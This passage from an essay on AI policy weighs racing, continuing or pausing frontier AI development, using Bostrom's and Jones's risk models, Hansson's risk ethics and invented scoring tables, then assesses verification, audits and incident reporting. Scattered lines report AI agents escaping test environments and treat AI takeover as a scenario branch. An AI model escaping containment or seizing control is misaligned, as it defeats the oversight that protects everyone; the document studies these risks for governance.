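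Bostrom suggests moving quickly until developers have a system capable of AGI, then pausing for a few months, or perhaps a few years, before deploying it widely. This proposal comes from a more elaborate model, in which he assumes that safety research progresses fastest in the first weeks and months after developers have such a system to study. The developer would use tests to decide when to launch. In his model, a system with a 10 per cent risk passes a test nine times out of ten and one with a 20 per cent risk passes eight times out of ten, so tests can expose very risky systems but hardly distinguish between those two.

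A late pause may well achieve more per month than an early one. But the plan assumes that developers can hold a very capable system securely while they study it, and in 2026 much weaker systems escaped from their test environments. The plan also shares a weakness with Aschenbrenner's hope of using a lead to work on safety. Bostrom puts present leads at a few months, so by the time the leading developer has such a system, it may be unable to stop without being overtaken.

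### What is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for wealth. In the more detailed of his two models, AI either kills everyone as soon as people adopt it or raises annual growth in consumption per person from 2 to 10 per cent. Without AI, 1 per cent of people die each year, and Jones discounts the future by a further 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births. He also assumes that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it, since Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

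Much then depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. On one standard assumption, if we call present consumption 1, a year of life at consumption *c* is worth 7 − 1/*c*. A year is worth 6 today, and no amount of money can make it worth more than 7. Adding up all future years gives these totals:

- without AI, 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325;
- with AI, 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7.

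The 0.02 is the discount rate plus the death rate, and the denominator of the second fraction in each line also includes the growth rate. Adopting AI is worthwhile if the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 is more than 325, so the risk of extinction must be below 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption from the first day would raise this limit only to 7.1 per cent.

But if AI also halves the death rate, the total with AI rises to 458 and the limit to 29 per cent. Jones explains that a lower death rate is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern whether people live or die, whereas extra wealth soon stops adding much. The only other assumption that gives a high limit is that each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, however rich people already are. The limit is then about 35 per cent even if nobody lives longer.

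Jones compares adopting AI at once with never adopting it, so his limits cannot be used to decide how long to wait. He accepts that delay may be best while research can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model to cover pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025 and then found that a pause was best in some cases.

Both models support the families' complaint mainly where AI would make people live much longer. A developer that justifies moving fast by pointing to medical benefits therefore needs good evidence that its systems will bring them. If the systems would mostly bring cheaper software and higher incomes, even a 5 per cent risk appears too high on Jones's figures.

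### People who are not yet born

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his 2026 paper, and a note at the top of the LessWrong version warns that other factors would matter to an overall judgment. His earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) included them and reached almost the opposite result. If humanity survives, it might settle other star systems and last for billions of years, so even a long delay would take away only a tiny part of its future, while extinction would take away all of it. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For example, if the future would last a billion years, 1 per cent of it is 10 million years.

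The 2003 essay and the 2026 paper are consistent because the essay considers what would be best for everyone who might ever live, while the paper considers only what would be best for people alive now, nearly all of whom would die during a delay of even a century.

Counting future people does not always favour caution, though. When Jones gives the future more weight in the version with infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not change the death rate, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves it. The risk rises in the second case because his model offers no later chance to adopt AI, so refusing it means shorter lives for all future generations. If people could adopt AI safely 20 years later, those generations would lose very little from the delay.

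Delay is also dangerous, since a nuclear war or an engineered plague might end humanity's future in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed such dangers against those of AI and was surprised how easily accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. This is worrying because the people who decide when to launch AGI may well be selfish in this way.

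The chooser should give future people the same weight under every option. If she counts them when she argues against racing but leaves them out when she adds up the deaths that a pause would cause, her comparison is unfair.

### Looking back as someone nobody asked

Suppose that a developer continued, its system took over, and millions of people died. A survivor who never worked on AI, owned no shares in an AI company and had no say in what the developer did might accept that its calculation was right, and that people like her could have expected to live longer if it went ahead. She can still object that the developer had no right to gamble with her life.

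Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides about his own heart, and a surgeon who operated on him against his will would commit a serious wrong even if the odds were good. The few people building superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone, including people who are healthy and people who have refused. Häggström counts himself among those who refuse in *Full Speed Ahead*, his reply to the 2026 paper. He was 58 when he wrote it, so he would have less to gain from waiting than most people, yet he finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

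*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. Hansson (2004) explains that this right can't be absolute, because if you had an absolute right not to be put at risk by others, nobody could drive a car in your town.

Nobody has found a principled way to say how small a risk must be before the right not to be exposed to it lapses. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* adds that it would be implausible to set a limit without considering the benefits. A one-in-a-million risk may be too high if somebody imposes it as a prank, but quite acceptable if it comes with clean water. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits for ignoring a risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million. Even an agreed limit would hardly help a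 frontier developer, because the risks that researchers and company leaders discuss are far above those usually called negligible.

Requiring everyone's consent also fails because, as Hansson concludes, we would all block one another. Your neighbour could forbid you to drive, and you could forbid him to heat his house with coal. A pause would need everyone's consent too, because it exposes people to risks, such as dying of a disease that AI might have cured.

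A more modest test is to ask whether an average person would accept the risk for herself in return for the benefit. Two of Hansson's arguments count against this test. First, reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty, so the average person has no single answer to give. Second, an average doesn't show who bears the risk. In his example, the average Swede would accept a polluting factory that does the country more good than harm overall, but the neighbours bear the whole risk to health and get only a small share of the profit.

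Hansson's own solution is to look at the whole practice to which a risk belongs. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. In traffic, for example, other drivers endanger you and you endanger them, but nearly everyone benefits from being able to travel and from the goods that lorries bring. Speed limits and driving tests keep the risk down, and compulsory insurance compensates many of its victims.

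### Does frontier AI meet Hansson's condition?

Frontier AI could benefit nearly everyone. If it cured most diseases and the cures reached poor countries, even people who never used a computer would gain. That would be a greater benefit than most people get in exchange for bearing the risks of air travel or the chemical industry.

But nobody has yet arranged this. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that participants in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. Jones assumes that consumption grows at the same rate for everyone, and does not model how a farmer in Malawi would get her share. To meet the condition, a developer or a government would need a way of sharing the gains that people could rely on before they bore the risk, not just a general expectation that wealth will spread.

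The risk is also much less mutual than the risks of traffic. The staff of a few companies expose 8 billion people to it, and almost none of those people expose the staff to anything similar in return. The staff would die in a catastrophe too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they have chosen the risk, and many are paid well to take it. Hansson thinks it matters morally whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune. Insurance, which does much to make traffic fair, could not compensate anyone after extinction.

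Even an arrangement that is better than nothing may be unfair if a safer one is available. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. In terms of lifespan, she loses almost nothing by waiting another year, and she gains whatever safety the year brings. A patient with an even chance of dying within the year has much more to lose by waiting. By the same formula, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, he should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 87 per cent. No single launch date is therefore best for both of them.

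Public support would make continuing easier to defend, although it would not amount to consent. A majority cannot waive the rights of the minority, and an American majority has no authority to accept risks for people in India. However, a decision that legislatures had debated and the public could reverse would be fairer than one made by a company's board. The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for going ahead. At present, developers decide how much risk to impose, within rather loose laws, and nobody has asked most of the people they endanger.

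Frontier AI in 2026 probably does not meet Hansson's condition, though binding safety standards, outside inspection and a credible way to share the benefits would bring it closer. These measures would do little to help a developer meet the condition if it still imposed a 20 per cent risk of death on everyone, because even a fair share of the benefits is hard to call an advantage if waiting a few years would have made them much safer to get.

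### Is withholding a cure as bad as imposing a danger?

Most people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out. If they are right, the survivor of the takeover has a more serious complaint than the families of those who died waiting. The developer put her in danger, whereas the patients' diseases would have killed them even if no AI company had existed. A dying man has a claim on other people's help, but that claim does not normally entitle him to have them risk strangers' lives.

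The distinction between the two complaints also explains why counting can't settle the matter. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman could stop it, but he would have a 90 per cent chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed, so about ten of them would probably die. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights.

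The patients could use the same story. A pause concentrates the harm on people who are already very ill to spare everyone else a smaller risk, so they may feel that they are being sent in to stop the leak. The comparison is imperfect, since the manager would send a healthy man into danger, while a pause leaves sick people in a danger they already face. But it shows that the patients, like those who fear AI, can object on grounds of fairness. Nobody will ever know which of them AI would have saved, but that is not a reason to dismiss them. Hansson observes that societies usually do much less for such statistical victims than for people they can identify, and that this is hard to justify when the suffering is the same.

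A developer that stops work merely fails to provide a benefit, but a government that bans the work prevents willing researchers from helping willing patients. If it banned a harmless drug that could have saved those patients, we would rightly hold it responsible for their deaths. The government could answer that, unlike the drug, superintelligence endangers third parties. Police who stop an ambulance from racing through a crowded market are protecting the crowd, and the patient's death does not by itself make them wrong. They would be wrong if the market were nearly empty, or if they kept the ambulance waiting for an hour after the crowd had gone.

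This suggests that the distinction between imposing a risk and delaying a benefit is real but has limits. As long as there is good evidence of a large risk, imposing it on everyone is harder to defend than delaying a benefit for a few years. If the risk is small or the delay is long, the delay can be harder to defend. People who reject the distinction altogether, as many utilitarians do, can rely on the calculations alone. Even those calculations, using the actual death rate, can support waiting several years when the risk is high.

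This is little consolation to a patient whose only hope is faster research. If the risk of AI fell on him alone, as the risk of an experimental drug does, he would have a very strong case for being allowed to take it, but it falls on other people too. Still, a pause on the most capable general systems need not stop everything that might save him. Researchers could go on using existing models, and specialised medical systems that pose no danger of takeover could be exempt. Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough of this kind, particularly against ageing, would make a much longer wait worthwhile. He calculates that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would harm people alive today no more than waiting less than ten does now. A government that paused frontier AI and funded such research heavily could tell the patient's family that it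 had tried to save him in another way. It would have a much weaker justification to offer them if it had also banned the medical systems because a simple rule was easier to enforce.

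## Comparing the options across the possible futures: a worked example

In the example below, the American government is deciding in December 2026 whether to race, continue or pause. Each option is scored by looking back on it from each kind of future. The scores run from 0, if the choice broke no moral requirement, to 10, if it could hardly have been more wrong. In a dilemma, Hansson's rule is to choose the option whose worst score is lowest.

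All the scores are invented, because nobody knows how to measure how unacceptable a choice is, but they can still show how the rule works and which opinions its verdict depends on. Each score is given from the viewpoint, within that kind of future, where the choice is hardest to defend. It reflects how wrong the choice was, not how bad the future is.

### Three advocates and their scores

An advocate of racing might enter these scores:

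| Racing advocate | Takeover | Adversary dominance | Lost benefits | Safe transition | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| Continue with safeguards | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Pause alone | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

She believes a rival will build the same systems whatever America does, so she sees little difference between the options after a takeover. Racing and continuing each score 4 because America risked everyone's lives. Pausing scores 3 because America took no part in building the fatal system, but also gave up its chance to build a safer one first.

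Her scores for dominance differ much more. She gives racing 2 because America did nearly all it could to win but guarded its models badly. She gives continuing 6 because America may have lost its lead during the months spent on tests, and pausing 9 because the government gave up the lead despite warnings. She also blames a pause for the patients who died waiting. Even after a safe transition, she gives pausing 2 because the country ran a needless risk and got the benefits late.

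An advocate of continuing thinks that haste adds a lot to the danger of takeover and that careful developers reduce it:

| Continuing advocate | Takeover | Adversary dominance | Lost benefits | Safe transition | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Continue with safeguards | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | **5** |
| Pause alone | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

He thinks a government that raced into a takeover has almost no defence, because it removed tests that might have caught the problem. Continuing is also a serious fault if a takeover follows, because nobody could show that the risk was low, but the government at least tried to find out. Pausing scores 4 in that future because it left the frontier to less careful developers. If racing ends well, he still gives it 3 because it put people in danger.

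An advocate of pausing thinks that nobody knows how to control the systems that developers are about to build:

| Pausing advocate | Takeover | Adversary dominance | Lost benefits | Safe transition | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Continue with safeguards | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Pause alone | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | **6** |

In her view, safeguards hardly excuse building a system that may kill everyone, so after a takeover, continuing scores only one point less than racing. Both also score badly after a safe transition, because people had to live with a large risk they never agreed to. She admits that a pause can go badly wrong. She gives it 6 if a rival takes over the world, because the government should have planned better for a rival that did not stop.

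No row consists only of zeros, so each advocate faces a dilemma. The rule selects the option each advocate already favours because the scores were chosen to express the three opinions. But an advocate who fills in such a table honestly may find that the rule selects a different option. If the racing advocate had to admit that her defence after a takeover scored 7 rather than 4, she would have to prefer continuing.

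The worst score in every row comes from takeover or dominance, so lost benefits never decide the result. Even the racing advocate could change pausing's score for lost benefits from 7 to 0 without changing the result. The rule would still count patients' deaths if their score were high enough, but in the third table that would mean raising pausing's score for lost benefits from 4 to above 9 before pausing lost. All three advocates also give racing 0 for lost benefits, which is generous, because a race can end in an accident and a ban. Raising that score would not change the result either, unless it became very high.

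Exchanging scores between the advocates shows how much of their disagreement is about the danger of AI itself. Suppose the pausing advocate convinces the racing advocate about takeover, and the racing advocate copies the pausing advocate's scores for takeover and for a safe transition, which both depend on how dangerous the systems are. The racing advocate's worst scores are then 10 for racing, 9 for continuing and 9 for pausing, so she gives up racing, but the other two options tie. If the pausing advocate instead copies the racing advocate's scores in those two columns, her worst scores become 5 for racing, 4 for continuing and 6 for pausing, and she chooses continuing. In both cases the advocate gives up her own option but does not clearly adopt her opponent's, because the two still disagree about dominance.

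### Adding a fourth option

All three tables leave out an option that many people favour, which is to continue with safeguards while seeking a joint pause. The advocate of continuing might score it like this:

| Continuing advocate | Takeover | Adversary dominance | Lost benefits | Safe transition | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with safeguards | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Continue while seeking a joint pause | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | **4** |

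The new option has a worst score of 4, so it replaces continuing, which had a worst score of 5, as his best option. The score for takeover falls by a point because the government tried to get everyone to stop, rather than just complaining that others would carry on. The score for dominance stays the same because America would not stop until its rival did. The score for lost benefits rises by a point because patients would have to wait if the talks succeeded.

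Both rows add up to 11, so averaging the four scores would not decide between them. The new option is better under the rule because it improves the future in which continuing is hardest to defend, and worsens one in which continuing was easier to defend.

The advocate should also revisit his first row, because leaving out a good alternative makes a chooser's favourite option look better than it is. Continuing is harder to defend if the government could also have sought a joint pause without giving up much, so the 5 for continuing might become a 6.

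The government earns the lower score only by making a real effort, such as a concrete offer with terms for checking compliance. Companies take a legal risk even by discussing a slowdown. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* mentions a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The accord, a one-page document that President Trump published on 29 September 2026, includes a promise by six American companies to "meet regularly" to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks this might work as the antitrust exemption that Amodei wanted. A government serious about a joint pause could grant the exemption outright.

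### A computer version with a different answer

In the computer version by Kolker and colleagues, the user enters the options, the branches that could follow each one, their probabilities and one or more moral principles. The program doesn't require scores for unacceptability. A user without exact probabilities can enter words such as "probable", which the program treats as 75 per cent, give or take 12.

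The program then compares every branch of one option with every branch of another using two critical questions. The first is whether this branch broke a principle that the other did not. The second is whether this option was more likely than the other to break that principle. A branch is open to criticism only if both answers are yes. The second question implements the information constraint, because a bad outcome does not count against the option that was less likely to cause it.

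The test case is an automated university library. A student logs on the night before a test, and the system finds that all the other students have borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which means using their data without permission, or ignore the data. If it recommends the book, there is a 60 per cent chance that the student uses it. He has a 70 per cent chance of passing if he uses it and a 30 per cent chance if he doesn't, so a recommendation raises his overall chance from 30 to 54 per cent. If the system recommends the book, there is also a 5 per cent chance that the other students find out.

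If only passing matters, the program recommends the book. It still recommends it if discovery is as bad as passing is good, but not if discovery is five times as bad, because the expected value of recommending it is then 0.54 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.29, just below the 0.30 for ignoring the data.

The most interesting test combines the value of passing with a rule against misusing data. Making a recommendation always breaks the rule, so it is open to criticism in every branch. Ignoring the data is open to criticism if the student fails, because a recommendation would have given him a better chance. Since neither option is acceptable in every branch, the program falls back on choosing the one with the highest probability of escaping criticism, which Kolker and colleagues call its acceptability. This is 0 for recommending and 0.30 for ignoring, so the program ignores the data, even though there is a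 70 per cent chance that it could fairly be criticised for doing so.

The same procedure works for AI policy with two principles, that there should be no takeover and no adversary dominance. Here are some invented probabilities for accelerating and pausing alone:

| | Takeover | Adversary dominance | Neither | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | **0.80** |
| Pause alone | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

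Accelerating is open to criticism after a takeover, because a pause would have made one less likely. But if a rival comes to dominate, the government can defend its choice, since a pause would have made that outcome more likely. Accelerating therefore avoids criticism with probability 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Pausing is open to criticism only after dominance, so it avoids criticism with probability 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The program selects accelerating because its probability is higher.

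Hansson's 2007 rule gives the opposite answer if the advocate of continuing applies it to the same two options. His worst score is 9 for accelerating and 8 for pausing alone, so he should pause. He can accept all the probabilities in the last table and still give these scores if he thinks a one-in-five chance of takeover is harder to justify than a three-in-ten chance of dominance.

The two fallbacks disagree because the program counts the probability of the criticised branches and weights every criticism equally, whereas Hansson's rule counts only the most serious violation. The program's method suits choices where all the possible wrongs are about equally grave. It seems less suitable for AI, since most people would not consider the loss of human control and the victory of a hostile state equally grave.

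The program's answer also depends on the estimated risk of dominance. If better intelligence about the rival lowers the risk of dominance after a pause from 0.30 to 0.15, the acceptability of pausing rises to 0.85 and the program picks pausing. The answer changes at a risk of 0.20, where the two options tie.

Other estimates hardly affect the program's result, even when they should. Suppose that a pause carries a 0.15 risk of dominance and lowers the risk of takeover only from 0.20 to 0.19. The program still picks pausing, with an acceptability of 0.85, because it does not count a takeover after a pause against that choice if racing was even slightly more likely to cause one. Yet the chance of one disaster or the other is 34 per cent after a pause and 30 per cent after racing. A human evaluator would surely consider a cut of one percentage point a poor excuse for pausing.

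*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, the 2025 follow-up, handles sequences of decisions. This is closer to real AI policy, where a government can pause now and resume in six months. The method also lets the user rank the principles. If a higher-ranked principle favours an option, the program drops any criticism of that option under a lower-ranked one.

In the example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying and Carla has a 10 per cent chance. According to the program, Hal should take the insulin if their lives rank equally. If Carla's life ranks first, he has to wait at home, because no benefit to him can justify a risk to her.

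Ranking has the same effect on the choice between racing and pausing. If "no takeover" ranks above "no dominance", the program picks a pause that lowers the risk of takeover from 0.20 to 0.19, even if the pause raises the risk of dominance to 0.80. With the opposite ranking and the probabilities in the table, it picks accelerating. Anyone who ranks the principles has therefore almost chosen between racing and pausing before estimating how large the risks are. The paper recommends its algorithm only for small problems, and anyone who uses it on a large one should at least try both rankings.

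### Measures that may be defensible in every branch

The factory owner could defend his fire alarm whether or not there was a fire. Some precautions against AI disasters may be defensible in the same way, and a government could take them whether it chose to race, continue or pause. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) look for investments worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by some quite different method. These include the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination. Language models wrote most of the report, and RAND staff directed, checked and revised it.

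They also warn that one can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Badly designed rules may favour large companies over start-ups, or discourage inventions that nobody will ever know about. So each measure must pass the same test as the options, in the branch where it is hardest to defend.

**Securing models** against theft helps under every option. It protects a lead in a race and stops a rival from using stolen models to catch up during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model of a leading and a following country. If the leader slows down, the follower will later need less time to catch up, even if the leader stays ahead throughout. The follower will need more time if less knowledge reaches it.

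Security is probably hardest to justify after a takeover by a model that almost no outsider had been allowed to examine. The company would have kept out thieves, but also researchers who might have noticed what was wrong, so it could defend its security only if it had given trusted evaluators access. People who could have used an open-weight model may also have a complaint, which is a reason to restrict only the most dangerous models. Protecting models against the most capable states may require a long pause, as Karnofsky feared, so a developer cannot simply add that protection to a plan to continue.

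**Reporting incidents** is useful because a failure at one company may be about to happen at another. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies and governments have put most of their effort into preventing disasters and too little into responding together when prevention fails. Other fields have ways to coordinate. International health rules require countries to pass on certain warnings within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents, so that people don't have to argue over terminology in an emergency.

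AI incidents are harder to classify. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, which might be a curiosity or the start of a catastrophe. False alarms make people trust the system less and press for weaker standards, while missed alarms let harm build up.

Incident reporting is therefore hardest to defend in the branch where companies sent in a thousand trivial reports and officials overlooked the one that could have prevented a takeover. The government could defend the system if it had set clear levels of severity, hired enough people to read the reports, and decided what to do about a serious one. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. Some reports would have to stay confidential for a time, since a detailed account of a new attack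 can help others repeat it.

**Outside evaluation** has the companies' support, at least on paper. Under the White House accord, outsiders should assess their safety practices. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

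None of this is binding. A former official who negotiated agreements with companies over foreign investment points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" they "should" adopt the controls. No government lawyer would accept those words in such an agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken it.

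An evaluation may also come too late. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A laboratory builds up what the paper calls review debt if it keeps starting new systems before anyone has resolved the serious doubts about the last one. Each laboratory would also announce in advance which checks it must complete before its next step. But the paper concedes that "a review finished on time can still be wrong".

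That makes evaluation hardest to defend when a model passes and then takes over. Suppose again that a test catches 60 of the 100 dangerous models in every 1,000. If the developers would otherwise have released all 1,000, the evaluation prevents 60 dangerous releases. If they would otherwise have held them all back out of doubt, but now release every model that passes, it leads to 40 dangerous releases. So a government can defend evaluation in this branch if it treated a pass as one piece of evidence and kept other safeguards, but has a poor defence if it dropped them because the auditors had approved the model.

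**Preparing verification** means developing ways to check a joint pause before anyone has agreed to one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers three main tasks: locating computing power, checking that nobody is using known computers for a large training run, and confirming that model evaluation results are genuine. Restrictions on research are harder to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

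Companies could start by regularly reporting how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the figures, as Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. He argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored computers. The reports might also help a government that never sought a pause, since they would show how fast companies were automating their own research.

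If no agreement ever comes, the government can defend the expense as the factory owner defended his alarm. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that better verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks, so the work might help bring about an agreement. The decision is harder to defend in a branch where officials use the new tools to spy on harmless research, so a government should set limits on the tools before building them.

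The hardest branch is probably one in which the tools gave a government the confidence to sign, and its partner then cheated. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement, acknowledges several gaps that a cheat could exploit. Researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. Only one analysis supports the belief that inspectors could detect a site with the power of 10,000 H100 chips, and it does not establish the smallest site they could detect. The survey also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what should happen if one caught the other cheating.

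Even good checks become less useful over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause in which computing power keeps growing while both countries comply, so a country that later decides to cheat can reach the frozen frontier sooner. Suppose that a secret project starting in 2027 would need 12 months to get there, and that its computing power doubles every year. If it started in 2029 instead, it would need about three months. The honest country would have to spend more on closer monitoring, until the checks might cost more than the agreement was worth. A government that had tested its tools only against the secret projects of 2027 would find that choice hard to defend if one succeeded in 2029.

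## Where the method does not decide

The worked example always produced a verdict or a tie because each advocate had given a number to every fault. Hansson provides no scale for such numbers, and without one a chooser may be unable to decide. She has to compare very different kinds of wrongs if every option is unacceptable from some viewpoint. If several options are acceptable from every viewpoint, she may take any of them but needs some other reason to pick one.

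### When every option fails

In a dilemma, Hansson's rule is to keep the worst fault as small as possible, so the chooser must be able to tell which of two faults is smaller. Kolker and colleagues remark that he gives no steps for comparing branches, and they had to devise their own. Hansson holds that the right choice in a dilemma is an option that is not morally inferior to any other, and he accepts that more than one option may qualify. Racing and pausing may both qualify if a government cannot say whether it would be worse to have risked everyone's lives or to have let a dictatorship gain lasting power. Better estimates of the risks might not help, because the government lacks a moral principle for weighing danger it imposes on people against danger it fails to protect them from.

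Some apparent dilemmas are not real, though, because anyone who looks hard for a viewpoint that discredits an option can nearly always invent one. During a six-month safety test, for example, an asteroid might arrive that only a better AI system could have deflected. In *Great Uncertainty*, Hansson (2004) calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it draws a conclusion just from the fact that an option may lead to certain consequences. In his example, a smoker who is told that cigarettes can kill him answers that thousands of things could kill him, including eggs, meat and milk if the newspapers are right, and that he cannot give them all up.

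The smoker is right that a mere possibility is not enough, but the evidence against cigarettes goes far beyond that. The fear of takeover also has some evidence behind it, since by December 2026 AI agents had broken out of their test environments. Nothing in particular supports the asteroid story, and one could just as easily imagine a disaster that only the six-month test prevented. The chooser can ignore a branch if she has no more reason to expect it after one option than after another, so better evidence can remove this kind of dilemma.

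If the dilemma is real, it is unclear whether the least bad option is wrong or merely regrettable. *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument* (Svoboda, 2015) discusses the same problem for plans to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Defenders say such a scheme would be justified in a climate emergency because it would probably be the best option left. Critics reply that the emergency might be a moral dilemma in which even the best option is wrong. A third possibility is that the scheme would not be wrong but would still call for agent-regret, which is what a careful driver feels after killing a child who ran into the road. She did nothing wrong, but it would be strange if she felt no worse than a bystander.

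Hansson sides with the critics, since even the best available option violates some moral requirement if its degree of unacceptability is above zero. This affects what a developer would owe after, say, an accident in 2028 that killed a hundred people. If it had wronged them, it would owe their families an admission of fault as well as help. A developer that helped to start a race also cannot excuse itself by saying that every option was bad by 2028. To describe its choice properly, it should look back on the earlier decision that left it with only bad options.

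### Does uncertainty give a developer more freedom?

Hansson thinks uncertainty tends to increase the number of permissible options. He imagines a man buying his wife a theatre ticket for her birthday, with two plays to choose from. If the man knows which play she would prefer, he will probably feel obliged to choose it, but if he has only a vague idea, he may feel free to choose the one he likes better.

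The doctor choosing between two drugs also has more freedom to choose either one if their estimated cure rates are uncertain. According to Hansson, this holds even when the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. An expected utility calculation would ignore such uncertainty because it doesn't change the average. Hansson also mentions an influential view that doctors in clinical trials may assign patients to treatments at random because nobody knows which treatment is best.

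This kind of freedom exists in AI policy. A government that has good reason to pause, but doesn't know whether five months or six would be better, may choose whichever is easier to administer. It is much less clear that the principle holds when the uncertain outcome is extinction.

Suppose a developer's best estimate is a 10 per cent chance that its next systems will kill everyone, but the evidence fits anything from 1 to 19 per cent. This uncertainty equally weakens the argument that the developer must stop because the risk is 10 per cent and the argument that it may go ahead because the risk is only 10 per cent. Which argument matters depends on whether stopping or going ahead needs to be justified.

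The doctor has to prescribe something, and neither drug is forbidden to begin with, so doubt only frees her from having to choose the better one. The developer doesn't have to build anything, and Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk unless something outweighs that right. If the argument for outweighing it depends on an uncertain figure, the right should stand. On his own principles, uncertainty about extinction seems to reduce the developer's freedom.

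The philosopher Christian Munthe states a principle that would support this conclusion. He holds that if an activity may produce great harm, society has reason to ensure that nobody undertakes it until someone has shown that its risks are not too serious. *What determines the price of precaution?*, which lists AI among its main examples, starts from the same requirement but insists that precaution must not systematically paralyse decision-making. It therefore rejects a complete ban on risking particular outcomes. It also holds that we have a moral reason, though not an absolute one, to improve the evidence on which we decide.

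Precaution can also take other forms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* covers versions that work as decision rules, set standards of evidence, or reverse the burden of proof. The last of these would require the developer to show that its systems are safe enough. But a government that pauses alone may also expose people to great harm, from a rival or from disease. If both had to prove their plans safe first, neither could act. A principle for dividing the burden between them is missing. Better evidence would make this less urgent, because if the risk were known to lie between 1 and 2 per cent, it would matter much less who has to prove what.

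### Why should the verdict change between branches?

Philosophers appear to have published no sustained critique of hypothetical retrospection, and Hansson himself raises the most serious objection. The chooser judges her decision by what she knows and values now, and may cite every other branch in her defence. Her knowledge, her values and the list of branches are the same whichever future she imagines, so an option that is acceptable from one viewpoint seems to be acceptable from all of them. If so, searching for the hardest viewpoint is pointless, and the advocates in the worked example were wrong to score the same option differently in different futures.

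Kolker and colleagues get different verdicts by letting the outcome count. In their program, an option that made takeover more likely is not criticized in branches where no takeover happened. This resembles how people talk after an accident, but it gives the chooser credit for luck, which Hansson's information constraint is meant to exclude.

Another explanation is that accidents teach us something. Hansson expects that after a serious accident we would almost certainly see our earlier conduct in a new light. That is true of real accidents, but an imaginary one cannot reveal a flaw in a monitoring system, because nothing has happened. The developer can only ask which of its assumptions it would suspect first after a takeover, and check that one now. OpenAI did something similar in September when it had its own agents try to break out of their test environments.

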